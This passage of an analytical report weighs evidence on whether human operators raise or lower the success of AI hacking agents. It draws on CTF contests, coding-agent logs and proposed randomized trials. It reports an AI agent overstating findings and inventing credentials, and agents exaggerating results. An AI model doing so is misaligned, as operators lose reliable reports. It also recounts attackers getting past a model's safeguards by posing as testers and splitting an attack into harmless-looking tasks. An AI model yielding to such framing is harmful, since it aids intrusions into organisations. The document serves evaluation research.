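The rescue rate of two out of five, or 40%, is also uncertain, with an exact 95% interval of about 5% to 85%. Students directing the same agent might have rescued fewer runs than its developers did. The best agent also ran on a model from 2025, and Sperisen and colleagues found that newer Claude models solved all of RAND's challenges. If a newer agent had solved 16 of these 17 challenges, guidance could have added at most one success, and it could have spoiled up to 16 instead of 12.

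Tang and colleagues conclude that agents work best on CTF challenges when a person helps with strategy and gets them out of dead ends. Their results support the narrower recommendation of letting the agent finish and then guiding it through the challenges it failed. With guidance from the start, the agent might solve more challenges or solve them sooner, but it could also miss some flags it would have found alone.

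## Hacking competitions in which teams chose how much to direct the AI

In Tang and colleagues' follow-up, the developers guided their agent only on challenges it had already failed. When contestants choose how much to direct the AI, some get involved from the start and others leave it alone. CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event, held such a contest in 2025, and its organisers report the results in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026).

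Teams that combined an agent with human help solved the most challenges. This is weak evidence against negative complementarity, because only five teams used an agent and each chose its own way of working.

### Three ways of working at CSAW

In the contest's main track, teams of up to three people had ten days to attempt 16 challenges. They could choose one of three modes for each challenge.

In the human-in-the-loop mode, people talked to a model to plan, debug and write code, and ran the tools themselves. In the autonomous mode, the model decided each step and ran the tools. People could build the agent beforehand, start it, watch it and stop it, but they could not edit prompts or type commands while it worked. In the hybrid mode, an agent ran its own tools and people stepped in selectively to get it past obstacles. Hybrid teams had to document each handover between person and agent.

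Xi and colleagues put each team in one category for the comparison. The 17 human-in-the-loop teams solved an average of 2.7 challenges, the 2 autonomous teams 5.5 and the 3 hybrid teams 7.7. The 2.7 average may be too low, because the paper's counts for individual challenges add up to 54 solves for these 17 teams, or 3.2 per team, but the order is the same either way.

The table uses those counts. Each percentage is the share of all possible solves, so a challenge that a team never tried counts as unsolved.

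| Category | Human-in-the-loop | Autonomous | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography (4 challenges) | 38% (26 of 68) | 63% (5 of 8) | 75% (9 of 12) |
| Web (3) | 29% (15 of 51) | 50% (3 of 6) | 33% (3 of 9) |
| Reverse engineering (3) | 12% (6 of 51) | 0% (0 of 6) | 44% (4 of 9) |
| Exploiting compiled programs (5) | 5% (4 of 85) | 20% (2 of 10) | 27% (4 of 15) |
| Miscellaneous (1) | 18% (3 of 17) | 50% (1 of 2) | 100% (3 of 3) |
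| All (16) | 20% (54 of 272) | 34% (11 of 32) | 48% (23 of 48) |

(The paper prints 60% for hybrid teams in cryptography, but its counts give 75%.)

The hybrid teams solved 5, 9 and 9 challenges, and the autonomous teams solved 5 and 6. One hybrid team only matched the weaker autonomous team, so the hybrids' lead comes from the other two. Even if all three hybrid teams had outscored both autonomous teams, that order would occur by chance one time in ten.

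Many people on the human-in-the-loop teams apparently asked the AI once or twice and stopped, whereas an agent would have run its own commands and tried again. The teams' low average therefore doesn't show that people gave the AI bad directions. Xi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label 48 of these teams' conversations, and it classed 29 as dependent on the AI, meaning that the model led the work. Two human reviewers checked 15 conversations and agreed with the labels on 12. The 29 dependent conversations averaged fewer than two rounds of messages. The best human-in-the-loop team solved 8 challenges, more than either autonomous team.

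### Where hybrids did not beat agents

The web challenges were the only category in which hybrid teams had a lower success rate than autonomous ones, 33% against 50%. Xi and colleagues suggest that human intervention adds little when an agent can already send a request, read the response and try again by itself. This is plausible, but each figure is based on only three solves. Most of the difference comes from one challenge, which both autonomous teams but only one hybrid team solved. If one of the autonomous teams had failed to solve it, both rates would have been 33%.

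In reverse engineering, however, the hybrid teams did better, making four of a possible nine solves while the autonomous teams made none of a possible six. Xi and colleagues think targeted guidance may help an agent make sense of an unfamiliar program. The developer who got Tang and colleagues' agent to study a program's code instead of trying to run it gave this kind of help. But the autonomous teams may just have built agents that were bad at reverse engineering. In Tang and colleagues' contest, the best agent solved two of the three reverse-engineering challenges without any guidance.

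The comparison also can't show how any hybrid team's agent would have done alone. Tang and colleagues ran their agents on the same models as the human teams' assistant, but the CSAW teams chose their own models and built their own software. If a hybrid team scored 9, its agent might have scored lower without the members' advice, or it might have scored 9 or even 10.

### Who chose which mode

Building an agent takes more programming skill than chatting with a model, so the teams that built one may already have been better at hacking. Xi and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against attributing the higher scores to autonomy alone.

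The paper also compares only the 22 teams that solved at least one challenge with valid evidence, out of 75 that registered and 38 that took part. It does not report which modes the other 16 participating teams used. If two of them had built autonomous agents that solved nothing, the true autonomous average would be 2.75 instead of 5.5. The missing teams may equally have been people using chatbots, in which case the human-in-the-loop average would be too high.

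The scoring gave teams a reason to leave a stuck agent alone even when help would have won a flag, because an autonomous run could earn more than the flag. Creativity counted for 50% of the score, solved challenges for 30% and presentation for 20%. If all 16 challenges had equal weight, each would be worth just under 2 points out of 100. The organisers also offered up to 25% in bonus credit for autonomous or customised frameworks with detailed records, even if the frameworks solved nothing.

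Imperial College London's *IN-CYPHER Hackathon* describes an event that banned human intervention and ranked teams by how much their agents solved alone. A rule like this gives a cleaner measure of what agents can do, but it leaves no teams that directed their agents for comparison.

Evidence from a later contest suggests that stronger teams are more likely to bring agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in its 2026 contest for businesses had a designated agent account, as did 33 of the top 100. That is 68% of the top 25 and 21% of the next 75. Hack The Box, which runs hacking contests and sells security training, says this doesn't prove that the agents caused the better results. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* says that the teams that brought agents were those that least needed help. Only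 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, so for some teams an account may have shown little more than good preparation.

This kind of selection makes agents look better compared with people working without them, but its effect on the comparison between directed and autonomous agents is harder to predict. Experts may direct their agents because they have useful advice, which would make direction look more helpful than it is for an average operator. Direction would look worse if experts instead built agents good enough to be left alone while weaker teams had to keep stepping in.

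### Hints that disqualified a run

Xi and colleagues also disqualified autonomous runs in which someone had given the agent the key to the solution. In their example, from a challenge outside the 16, a user's prompt named the weaknesses to exploit and explained how to use one of them. The agent found the flag, but the organisers could not tell which steps it would have discovered by itself.

Hidden human help raises the apparent success rate of agents working alone, which makes open human direction look less useful, or even harmful. The autonomous teams made 11 of a possible 32 solves. If three of those had depended on undisclosed hints, the agents' real success rate would be 25% instead of 34%, and the hybrid teams' lead would be 23 percentage points instead of 14.

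Disqualifying the run protects the autonomous score from this error but creates a smaller one, because the challenge then counts as unsolved even though the agent might have found the flag without the hint. It also removes the run from the data on human direction, although the hint may have been what allowed the agent to succeed. Moving the run to the hybrid category would have kept that information.

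The organisers could enforce the rule only because teams had to submit complete records of their conversations, their agents' actions and their code. Over 2024 and 2025 the organisers rejected eight submissions, including some in which the final script contained the flag instead of computing it.

The rule let teams give general advice before a run. In a separate track for experts, one team wrote step-by-step procedures into its agents' instructions, based on how experienced people solve each kind of challenge. Its agents counted as fully autonomous even though they were following a human plan. An autonomous score in these contests therefore measures how well an agent performs with good instructions and no human intervention during the run, a setup that is probably close to what a competent attacker would use.

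### The Neurogrid figures

Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, makes a much larger comparison, based on the company's Neurogrid contest of November 2025. It covers 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams that each attempted at least one of the same 36 challenges, in separate events. The human event was called "Human-Only 2025", according to *Neurogrid CTF*, an account by diemoeve, a contestant who finished in its top four.

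The reported success rates for this contest differ mainly because they cover different teams or average the results in different ways.

| Figure | What it compares | Teams included |
|---|---|---|
| 73% against 46% | Teams that solved at least one challenge | All that attempted one |
| 27% against 16% | Share of challenges solved | Those that solved at least one |
| 3.2 times | Success rates on each challenge, as an average of ratios | All that attempted one |
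| 1.69 times | The same average of ratios | Top 5% of each group |

The first two rows show that 73% of AI teams solved at least one challenge and that those teams solved an average of 27% of the challenges. Multiplying the two gives an average of about 20% across all active AI teams. The same calculation gives about 7% for human-only teams, so the AI teams' success rate was about 2.7 times as high.

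The company's figure of 3.2 is larger because the company calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 4% of the time, while human teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 4, which average 3, although the AI teams' overall success rate is only 2.1 times as high. This method gives a challenge that hardly anyone solved as much weight as one that hundreds of teams solved.

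Hack The Box's press release attributes the 16% to "top human-only teams", and IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* repeated this. The company's longer report gives the 27% and 16% as figures for teams that solved at least one challenge, which is much more likely to be right. Sixteen per cent of 36 challenges is about six, a poor result for top teams in a contest where the best human team solved all 36. The mistake may have happened because 27 divided by 16 is 1.69, which is also the ratio for the top 5%.

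### Elite and less skilled teams

Elite teams gained the most speed from using AI, while less skilled teams gained the most in challenges solved. In the top 5%, AI teams completed challenges about 4.1 times as fast as human teams. Lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams, and Hack The Box says they often got stuck in unproductive loops. The AI teams' advantage in success rates shrank as teams got better, from 3.2 times across the whole field to 2.84 in the top quarter, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top 5%. Press coverage described large gains for elite teams and weaker results for less skilled ones, which is true only of speed.

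The speed figures are less reliable than the success rates. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved something, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. Both could be true, since Hack The Box used medians and a few very slow teams could raise the mean. Speed figures also cover only the teams that solved a given challenge, and the kind of team that did so may have differed between the two groups.

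Hack The Box sorted teams by their final ranking and described the tiers as early-career, mid-career and elite, but it also did not measure anyone's skill directly. The top 5% of AI teams is only six teams, compared with 48 in the top 5% of human teams.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. There were eight times as many human teams, so the best team overall would be human about 89% of the time even if both groups had the same distribution of ability. The company nevertheless presents the result as a sign of human superiority on the hardest problems.

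The result does suggest that an elite operator might have helped. In the student contest, human teams failed most of the challenges that the best agent failed, but at Neurogrid one human team solved everything, including three challenges that no AI team could solve. If its members had been directing the best AI team's agent, they could probably have helped it solve some of the four challenges it failed, though they could also have caused it to fail some of the 32 it solved.

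Hack The Box has a commercial interest in these conclusions because it sells training to the people it says companies must retrain. It also launched a product for testing AI agents alongside people on 3 December, less than two weeks after the contest, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025). A news site published its briefing, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, as content that Hack The Box created and paid for. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to rely on them more than on the advice drawn from them.

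### Whether the AI teams worked alone

The Neurogrid AI teams had some human direction, but the amount varied. Hack The Box says in its report that they operated "with human-in-the-loop oversight", but in its press release it says only that they often did. It also says they used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software, but that doesn't show how much people intervened.

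One contestant's account shows that the distinction between autonomous and human-directed agents was unclear. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes the event as an AI-only contest in which agents competed autonomously. 0ca's agent came fifth with 38 of 45 flags, and he says he solved nothing manually. But he watched for agents that had stopped and encouraged them to try new approaches. He also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the code editor Cursor to solve five challenges, in a phase he calls "Human-in-the-Loop".

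He had already used the same model in his own agent software, so his guidance may explain why those five were solved, but a fresh attempt in different software might also have worked. When he switched to Claude Code, still with Sonnet 4.5, he solved three more challenges, which he credited to the better software.

The winning team's account also leaves unclear how much people directed the AI. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, describe an agent that captured 41 of the 45 flags at Neurogrid with minimal intervention. They also write that people can operate their software remotely during contests, but they don't report how often anyone did so at Neurogrid. They work for the company that sells the software. *CAI* (2025), a paper on the same software, describes an earlier contest entry as "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision.

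In Neurogrid, teams using AI did better than teams without it. The teams were not assigned at random, so this is at most evidence that AI helped the people using it. Hack The Box concludes that combinations of humans and AI win "at every tier", but it had no group of agents working alone to compare them with.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who won Neurogrid, had hurt their results in earlier contests simply by stopping their agent early. At Cyber Apocalypse, a 72-hour contest with 8,129 teams, they deliberately stopped it after three hours, when it had captured 30 of the 77 flags and ranked 22nd. Other teams kept playing, and the agent finished 859th. It would almost certainly have captured more flags if it had kept running. The team later improved how well the software ran for long periods and committed to 48 hours of continuous operation in the contests that followed, including Neurogrid.

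## How operators interrupt, misdirect and distrust agents

The simplest way for a person to lower an agent's success rate is to stop it while it is still productive, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did after three hours at Cyber Apocalypse. Operators can also keep an agent waiting for approval, point it at the wrong part of a target, or discard good work because they don't trust it. Contest chat logs show how people used an assistant, but nobody appears to have published figures on how often operators of hacking agents do any of these things.

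The best records of how people supervise agents come from programmers who use coding agents. Like hacking operators, they watch an agent run commands over many steps. But they seldom have a flag to show whether the work succeeded, and no defenders are trying to keep them out.

### Interruption

Interruptions take time, and context can be lost. An operator who returns to a run has to work out what has happened since he last looked, and the agent has to fit his new instruction into a plan it has already partly carried out.

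By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

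Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may attempt harder tasks.

Most approvals probably change nothing. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for agents' permission requests at 93%. At that rate, the operator in the earlier delay example, who spent half the available time on 60 requests, would have refused about four. The delay could be justified if one of those four would have ruined the attack, but an operator who approves that often may no longer be reading the requests. The programmer Simon Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" and prefers an automatic mode to constant approval, though his concern is safety, not speed.

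For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. The researchers read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common problems was users ending the session before the agent had produced anything useful.

This links interruption to failure, but it doesn't show that the agents would have succeeded if left alone. A language model assigned the ratings, and an unfinished session could hardly receive a high one. Some users may also have stopped because they already had what they needed. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 7% came from people who had received enough help to continue alone, and another 7% from people who wanted to take the next step themselves. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or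 supply missing technical context (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so many interruptions could have been attempts to rescue sessions that were already going badly.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system in which a person supervises agents that browse the web and write code. In a small usability study, 12 people each supervised three everyday tasks at once, including ordering a pizza. They complained most about waiting. Some found it hard to tell what had happened when they returned to a task, and several disliked having to approve a new plan they had just asked for. Many changed the plan during the run, with mixed results. One participant complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do" and did not adapt when the participant added an option.

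The study didn't measure whether these interruptions lowered the success rate. A hacking operator would probably find catching up much harder than the study's participants did, because somebody who joins a 40-hour attack in its thirtieth hour has more to read.

### When the agent asks for help

Operators who wait for the agent to ask for help should avoid many bad interruptions. *Magentic-UI* tested this on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches, reading files and writing code. Language models simulated two users. One ran on a stronger model than the agents, and the other ran on the same model as the agents but had a human-written plan for each task. Both could comment on the agent's plan before the run, answer its requests for help, and supply an answer if it gave none.

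| Condition | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% (49) | None |
| With a user on a stronger model | 42.6% (69) | 4.3% (about 7) |
| With a user who had a written plan | 51.9% (84) | 10% (about 16) |

Requests for help can't account for all of the large gains. With the stronger user, the agent completed 20 more tasks but asked for help in only about seven. Most of the improvement must have come from comments on the plan, the user's answers at the end, or chance. The informed user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29, and sometimes accidentally gave away the solution. The experiment is therefore better evidence for briefing the agent well and having a backup when it gives up than for helping it during the run.

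The paper calls these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can intervene at any time. That would be true only if the additional interventions helped more runs succeed than they caused to fail.

Vasudev and colleagues tested an automated critic that chose when to intervene, and it lowered the success rate of all three agents on 30 GAIA tasks. Even with the best version of the critic for each agent, success fell by 4.4 points for two agents and 30 for the third. Unlike Magentic-UI's users, the critic gave no specific advice, and the two studies used different models. The comparison therefore only suggests that giving an agent useful information when it requests it matters more than watching it closely.

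Agents can also ask too often. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), agents translating six programs asked for guidance 125 times. Another agent answered 96 of these requests, and a person handled the other 29 in roughly five minutes each. This took the person about two and a half hours; at that rate, answering every request would have taken more than ten. In ten of the 29 cases, the person only had to clarify what the task required, which a better briefing might have covered.

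Another approach is to predict when a person will want to step in. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, trained models on records of people supervising a web-browsing agent and built the predictions into live agents. Users rated these agents 36.8% more useful, but the rating doesn't measure how often the agents succeeded. The models also learned when people intervene, which may not be when they should.

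The effect of timing by itself is still unclear. *SWE-Shift* (2026) changes a coding agent's task at nine scheduled points, from early in the work to late. This is a good way to study timing, but it tests how an agent copes with new requirements, not whether it benefits from advice. There seems to be no comparable experiment in which people direct a hacking agent.

### Misdirection

Operators misdirect an agent when they give it a wrong theory of how the attack will work, or an order so narrow that it excludes the right route. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, contains the best record of this, taken from a real investigation. Wiz, a cloud security company, had detected suspicious activity on a customer's server and wanted to know how the intruder got in.

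The investigators gave an agent three web directories from an initial scan. The agent spent about an hour and 500 tool calls on them, pursued a sophisticated flaw it could not exploit, and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a much wider scan and found the intruder's entry point in about five minutes.

The agent treated a list of starting points as a boundary, although nobody had told it to stay within those directories. An operator could therefore restrict an agent in the same way without intending to.

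But Wiz Research and Irregular did not run the agent without the list, so they can't show that the list caused the failure. An agent without the list might also have missed the real entry point, since in one of their laboratory challenges, agents given no such hint often overlooked a folder left open to the internet. The five minutes also overstate the investigator's advantage over the agent, because the investigator had watched it fail and knew where not to look.

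The laboratory challenges provide the main evidence that human direction helps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attempted ten challenges modelled on real break-ins. All three solved the same nine when told which website to attack. When the researchers instead gave them the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find vulnerabilities anywhere on it, the agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site and were less likely to pursue a promising lead in depth.

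The comparison supports only the claim that agents did better with a well-chosen target. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* overstates this as AI succeeding "only with human guidance". Naming a website is a briefing, so these runs still count as agent-alone. The study did not test agents steered by a person during a run, although Wiz Research and Irregular conclude that combining human direction with AI execution is the best approach.

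The briefing was also better than most attackers could write. Each website was known to contain a vulnerability, because an experienced tester had already solved the challenge. Outside the laboratory, an operator may pick a secure website.

In a made-up example, an agent succeeds in 40% of attempts when it can search a whole network, in 80% when its operator restricts it to the right part, and never when the operator restricts it to the wrong part. The operator then has to choose correctly more than half of the time to raise the agent's success rate. This condition explains how a set target could help in the challenges while a short list of directories may have hurt in the investigation.

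Even with the broad scope, a success cost between $1 and $10 in model fees. Narrowing the target would save at most about $6, which pays for only a few minutes of a professional's time. Attackers who can repeat attempts unnoticed may therefore get better value from another run than from expert direction, except on challenges that the agents solve only with a set target.

Both companies have an interest in how people read these results. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, and Irregular tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had raised $80 million from investors, according to CTech. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) repeats their claim that work an agent does for under $50 would cost close to $100,000 if people did it. The bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) listed in the study total $92,300, which may be the source of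 that figure. But bounties don't measure labour costs, and $12,000 of the total is for the challenge that no agent solved.

The models are also from 2025. Wiz Research and Irregular expected later agents to get better at choosing where to focus. The agents that solved AISI's Zero Energy range in December 2026 received only their objective.

### Distrust

Distrust lowers the success rate when an operator rejects sound output. One form of it is algorithm aversion, a term Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced in 2015 after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had also seen the algorithm do better. The opposite error is over-reliance, which means trusting automation when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley described both problems in 1997, calling over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse".

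The biology and medical trials found clear signs of disuse, but the coding records are harder to interpret. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users objected to the agent's work after 45.7% of prompts, and only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the users' saved versions. These rates could reflect heavy distrust, but nobody checked how much of the rejected work was sound. Some of the objections were reports that the code had failed, which aren't evidence of aversion to algorithms.

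The same people can also trust agents too much. One participant in the *Magentic-UI* study noticed the agent looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website, said that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

Some evidence also suggests that closer human involvement improves an agent's work. Baumann and colleagues' automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where agents wrote almost all the code, compared with 0.15 where people and agents wrote it together. Joint sessions also cost about a third as much per line. But users chose how to work and may have left different kinds of project to the agent, so the comparison can't show that human involvement caused these differences.

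In May 2026, several companies that had tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on finding flaws in real software said the models still needed skilled people, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. They found that the models worked best when experienced researchers guided the work and told real flaws from noise. About 30% of the findings at Palo Alto Networks were false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project Curl, reported that Mythos had found one minor bug in it and raised several false alarms.

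A human expert who discards false findings is useful, and an operator has good reason to distrust a model that produces them. But none of these reports compares a directed agent with the same agent left alone. Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with the models, when it normally finds 5 to 10 a month. That comparison measures how much AI helped the company's researchers, so it can't show whether their direction helped the AI. Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and XBOW, which all contributed findings, also sell security products or services, so they benefit if customers think powerful models need expert handling. Stenberg sells no such product, and his experience also suggests that the models need it.

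The reports are compatible with agents doing well alone in CTF challenges, because capturing a flag shows that the attack worked. But a suspected flaw in a large program may take an expert hours to confirm. Wiz Research and Irregular likewise found that agents exaggerated their findings more when they had no clear sign of success. When a claim is easy to test, as with a stolen password, the operator doesn't need to decide whether to trust the agent.

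Models can do some of the checking themselves. Axios reports that Cisco got better results when it told models to make their claims checkable and then verify them than when it told them to be more careful.

In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the US Army Cyber Institute name a lack of trust between operators and agents as one of the main obstacles to military use. They base this on expert discussion and a literature review, not an experiment. Nobody yet knows how often hacking operators reject sound output from an agent.

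### An espionage campaign with few human decisions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of attackers directing an agent. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

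Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen credentials, and deciding which data to take. They made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's announcement. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

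This is step approval limited to a few important steps, and it would cause little delay if the operators answered promptly. However, the account gives only the time they spent on decisions, not how long the agent waited for answers. Five ten-minute approvals could still delay an attack by days if the requests arrive at night.

The operators had to check Claude's results because it overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data, including credentials that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent could test a password by itself, but it might need a person to judge whether a supposedly secret document was already public.

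The operators may also have made the agent less effective by hiding the purpose of the work. To get past Claude's safeguards, they claimed to be security testers and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude therefore lacked context that an honest client could have put in the briefing. Anthropic did not measure the effect on its performance, and an attacker using a model without safeguards wouldn't have to hide the purpose.

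The attackers succeeded against only a handful of about 30 targets, but many of the targets were probably well defended, and no agent attacked them without human direction for comparison. These capable attackers chose to direct an agent lightly, probably so that they could attack many organisations at once. The case doesn't show that this worked better than giving the agent more direction or less. The account comes from one company, which sells the model and could see only what passed through its own systems.

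### Why logs mislead

Comparing runs in which people stepped in with runs in which they didn't can give the wrong answer, even with more logs like these and every log complete, because people don't choose at random which runs to step into.

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. Sixty are healthy and succeed 90% of the time, while 40 are stuck and would succeed 10% of the time without help. An operator helps only the stuck runs and raises their success rate to 30%.

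| Runs | Number | Successes without the operator | Successes with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Stuck | 40 | 4 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 66 |

The operator has added eight successes. But in the log, the runs he helped succeed 30% of the time and those he left alone succeed 90% of the time, so his help seems to have done a lot of harm.

The error can also make harmful intervention look helpful. Suppose the operator ignores the stuck runs and intervenes in the healthy ones, lowering their success rate from 90% to 70%. The runs he touched succeed far more often than the ones he left alone (70% against 10%), but his interventions have cut total successes from 58 to 46.

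Real users behave more like the first operator. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded 20 people supervising an agent on 20 web tasks each. Participants often stepped in when the agent chose the wrong item, acted too soon, or kept repeating an action that didn't work. They also stepped in to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, so an intervention doesn't always mean the agent was failing.

Elapsed time creates a similar problem. When Magentic-UI's agents browsed the web without supervision, the median successful task took 114 seconds and the median failure took 237. Many successful runs end before an operator would think to interrupt, so runs that last long enough for one to step in are more likely to be failing already.

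Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that its staff's success rate with Claude Code on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer interruptions may have raised the success rate, or staff may have interrupted less because the agent was failing less. New models and practice with the tool could explain both changes.

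Researchers could try to correct for this by comparing stuck runs that received help with stuck runs that didn't. They would need to know which runs were stuck before anyone intervened, but the operator may have noticed something that the log doesn't record. If the operator helps only the stuck runs that look recoverable, even this comparison will overstate the benefit of helping.

Replaying a log without the operator doesn't solve the problem either. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, note that each user message responds to what the agent has just done, so the recorded messages may no longer make sense if a new agent acts differently. They built a simulated user that adapts its replies to the new agent. Its replies scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real user's, and 45 when it had to write three in a row. In about half of the replays, it asked for work that the real user had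 never requested.

The agent's actions in a recording depend just as much on what the user did. Deleting an operator's instructions from the log of a hacking run leaves in the actions the agent took because of them, and does not show what the agent would have tried instead.

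## How a trial could detect harm from human direction

A trial can show whether operators help if researchers randomly assign people to conditions and also let the agent work alone. Logs are not enough, because operators often step into runs that are already failing.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a study of harmful uplift measure at least the success rates of people working alone (*H*), the agent working alone (*A*) and the agent under human direction (*D*). People working alone can still use ordinary tools such as web search.

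Vaccaro and colleagues' main measure is *D* divided by *H*, which leaves out the agent-alone condition. Suppose novices never succeed unaided and succeed 5% of the time with an agent, while the agent would succeed 90% of the time alone. The ratio is then infinite, which they treat as a sign that the agent has given people a new ability. That is correct, but the ratio would also be infinite if the novices had succeeded 90% of the time with the agent. Their other measure, *D* divided by the larger of *H* and *A*, is about 0.06, because the novices lost nearly all of the agent's success.

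### Keeping everything else equal

In a hacking trial, all three conditions need the same challenges and time limit. The two with AI also need the same model, tools and token budget. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model's version, because a developer may update the model during the study.

Researchers should tell operators that they may leave the agent alone for the whole run, and should base their pay on captured flags. Otherwise, people who volunteer for a study of working with AI may feel obliged to contribute, and the trial would then measure a loss caused by its own instructions.

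Researchers can also distinguish harm caused by an operator's briefing from harm caused by later interventions. Each operator writes a briefing and directs one run that starts from it, while other copies of the agent start from the same briefing and receive no further help. The difference in success rate between the directed and unassisted runs is the effect of intervening. Comparing the unassisted runs with runs that start from the researchers' own prompt gives the effect of the briefing.

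An agent can attempt a challenge any number of times, since each run starts without memory of the last. But people remember how they solved a challenge, so a trial needs different people to attempt it in each condition.

The directed condition should come in several versions that differ only in the interface. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Condition | What happens during the run | Success rate |
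|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Nobody intervenes | 80% |
| Occasional steering | The operator watches and intervenes if he wants to | 76% |
| Step approval | The agent waits for the operator to approve each action | 62% |
| Automatic approval | The agent waits just as long, and software approves everything | 66% |
| Chat relay | The operator copies commands and output by hand | 41% |
| Human alone | The person works without AI | 20% |

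Under automatic approval, a control that involves no operator, the agent here loses 14 points from waiting. Under step approval it loses 18, so the operators' decisions account for only about 4 of those points. Researchers who left out the automatic approval control might blame the operators' judgement for the whole loss. If they tested only chat relay and people working alone, they would report an uplift of 21 points, although an attacker who let the agent work without direction would gain 60.

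The human-alone condition is hard to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, warns that participants may come across AI in search engines or use it at home after hours. This would raise *H* and make the uplift look smaller. It would not affect the difference between *D* and *A*, which doesn't depend on that group. A participant in the directed condition who secretly used a second agent would be a bigger problem for the comparison, because that could change *D*.

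Detecting a small drop in success requires a large trial. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, and recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50% by that standard, researchers would need about 640 independent attempts in each of the two conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number to about 970 per condition.

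Even 640 attempts would take 640 hours of supervision if each lasted an hour. They would take nearly 10,000 hours if each lasted 15.4 hours, the median length of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

### Ten professionals and no directed condition

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten security professionals with several agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. One of the agents was ARTEMIS, which they built to keep models working through long attacks by dividing the work among sub-agents. The study had no condition in which people directed the agents, so it could not test whether human direction lowers their success.

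Each confirmed flaw earned points for its severity and technical difficulty. The better of two ARTEMIS configurations scored 95.2 points, more than nine of the ten professionals, who averaged 61.2. A researcher watched every run and could stop it, but nobody directed ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues deliberately left out tools designed for people and AI to share the work.

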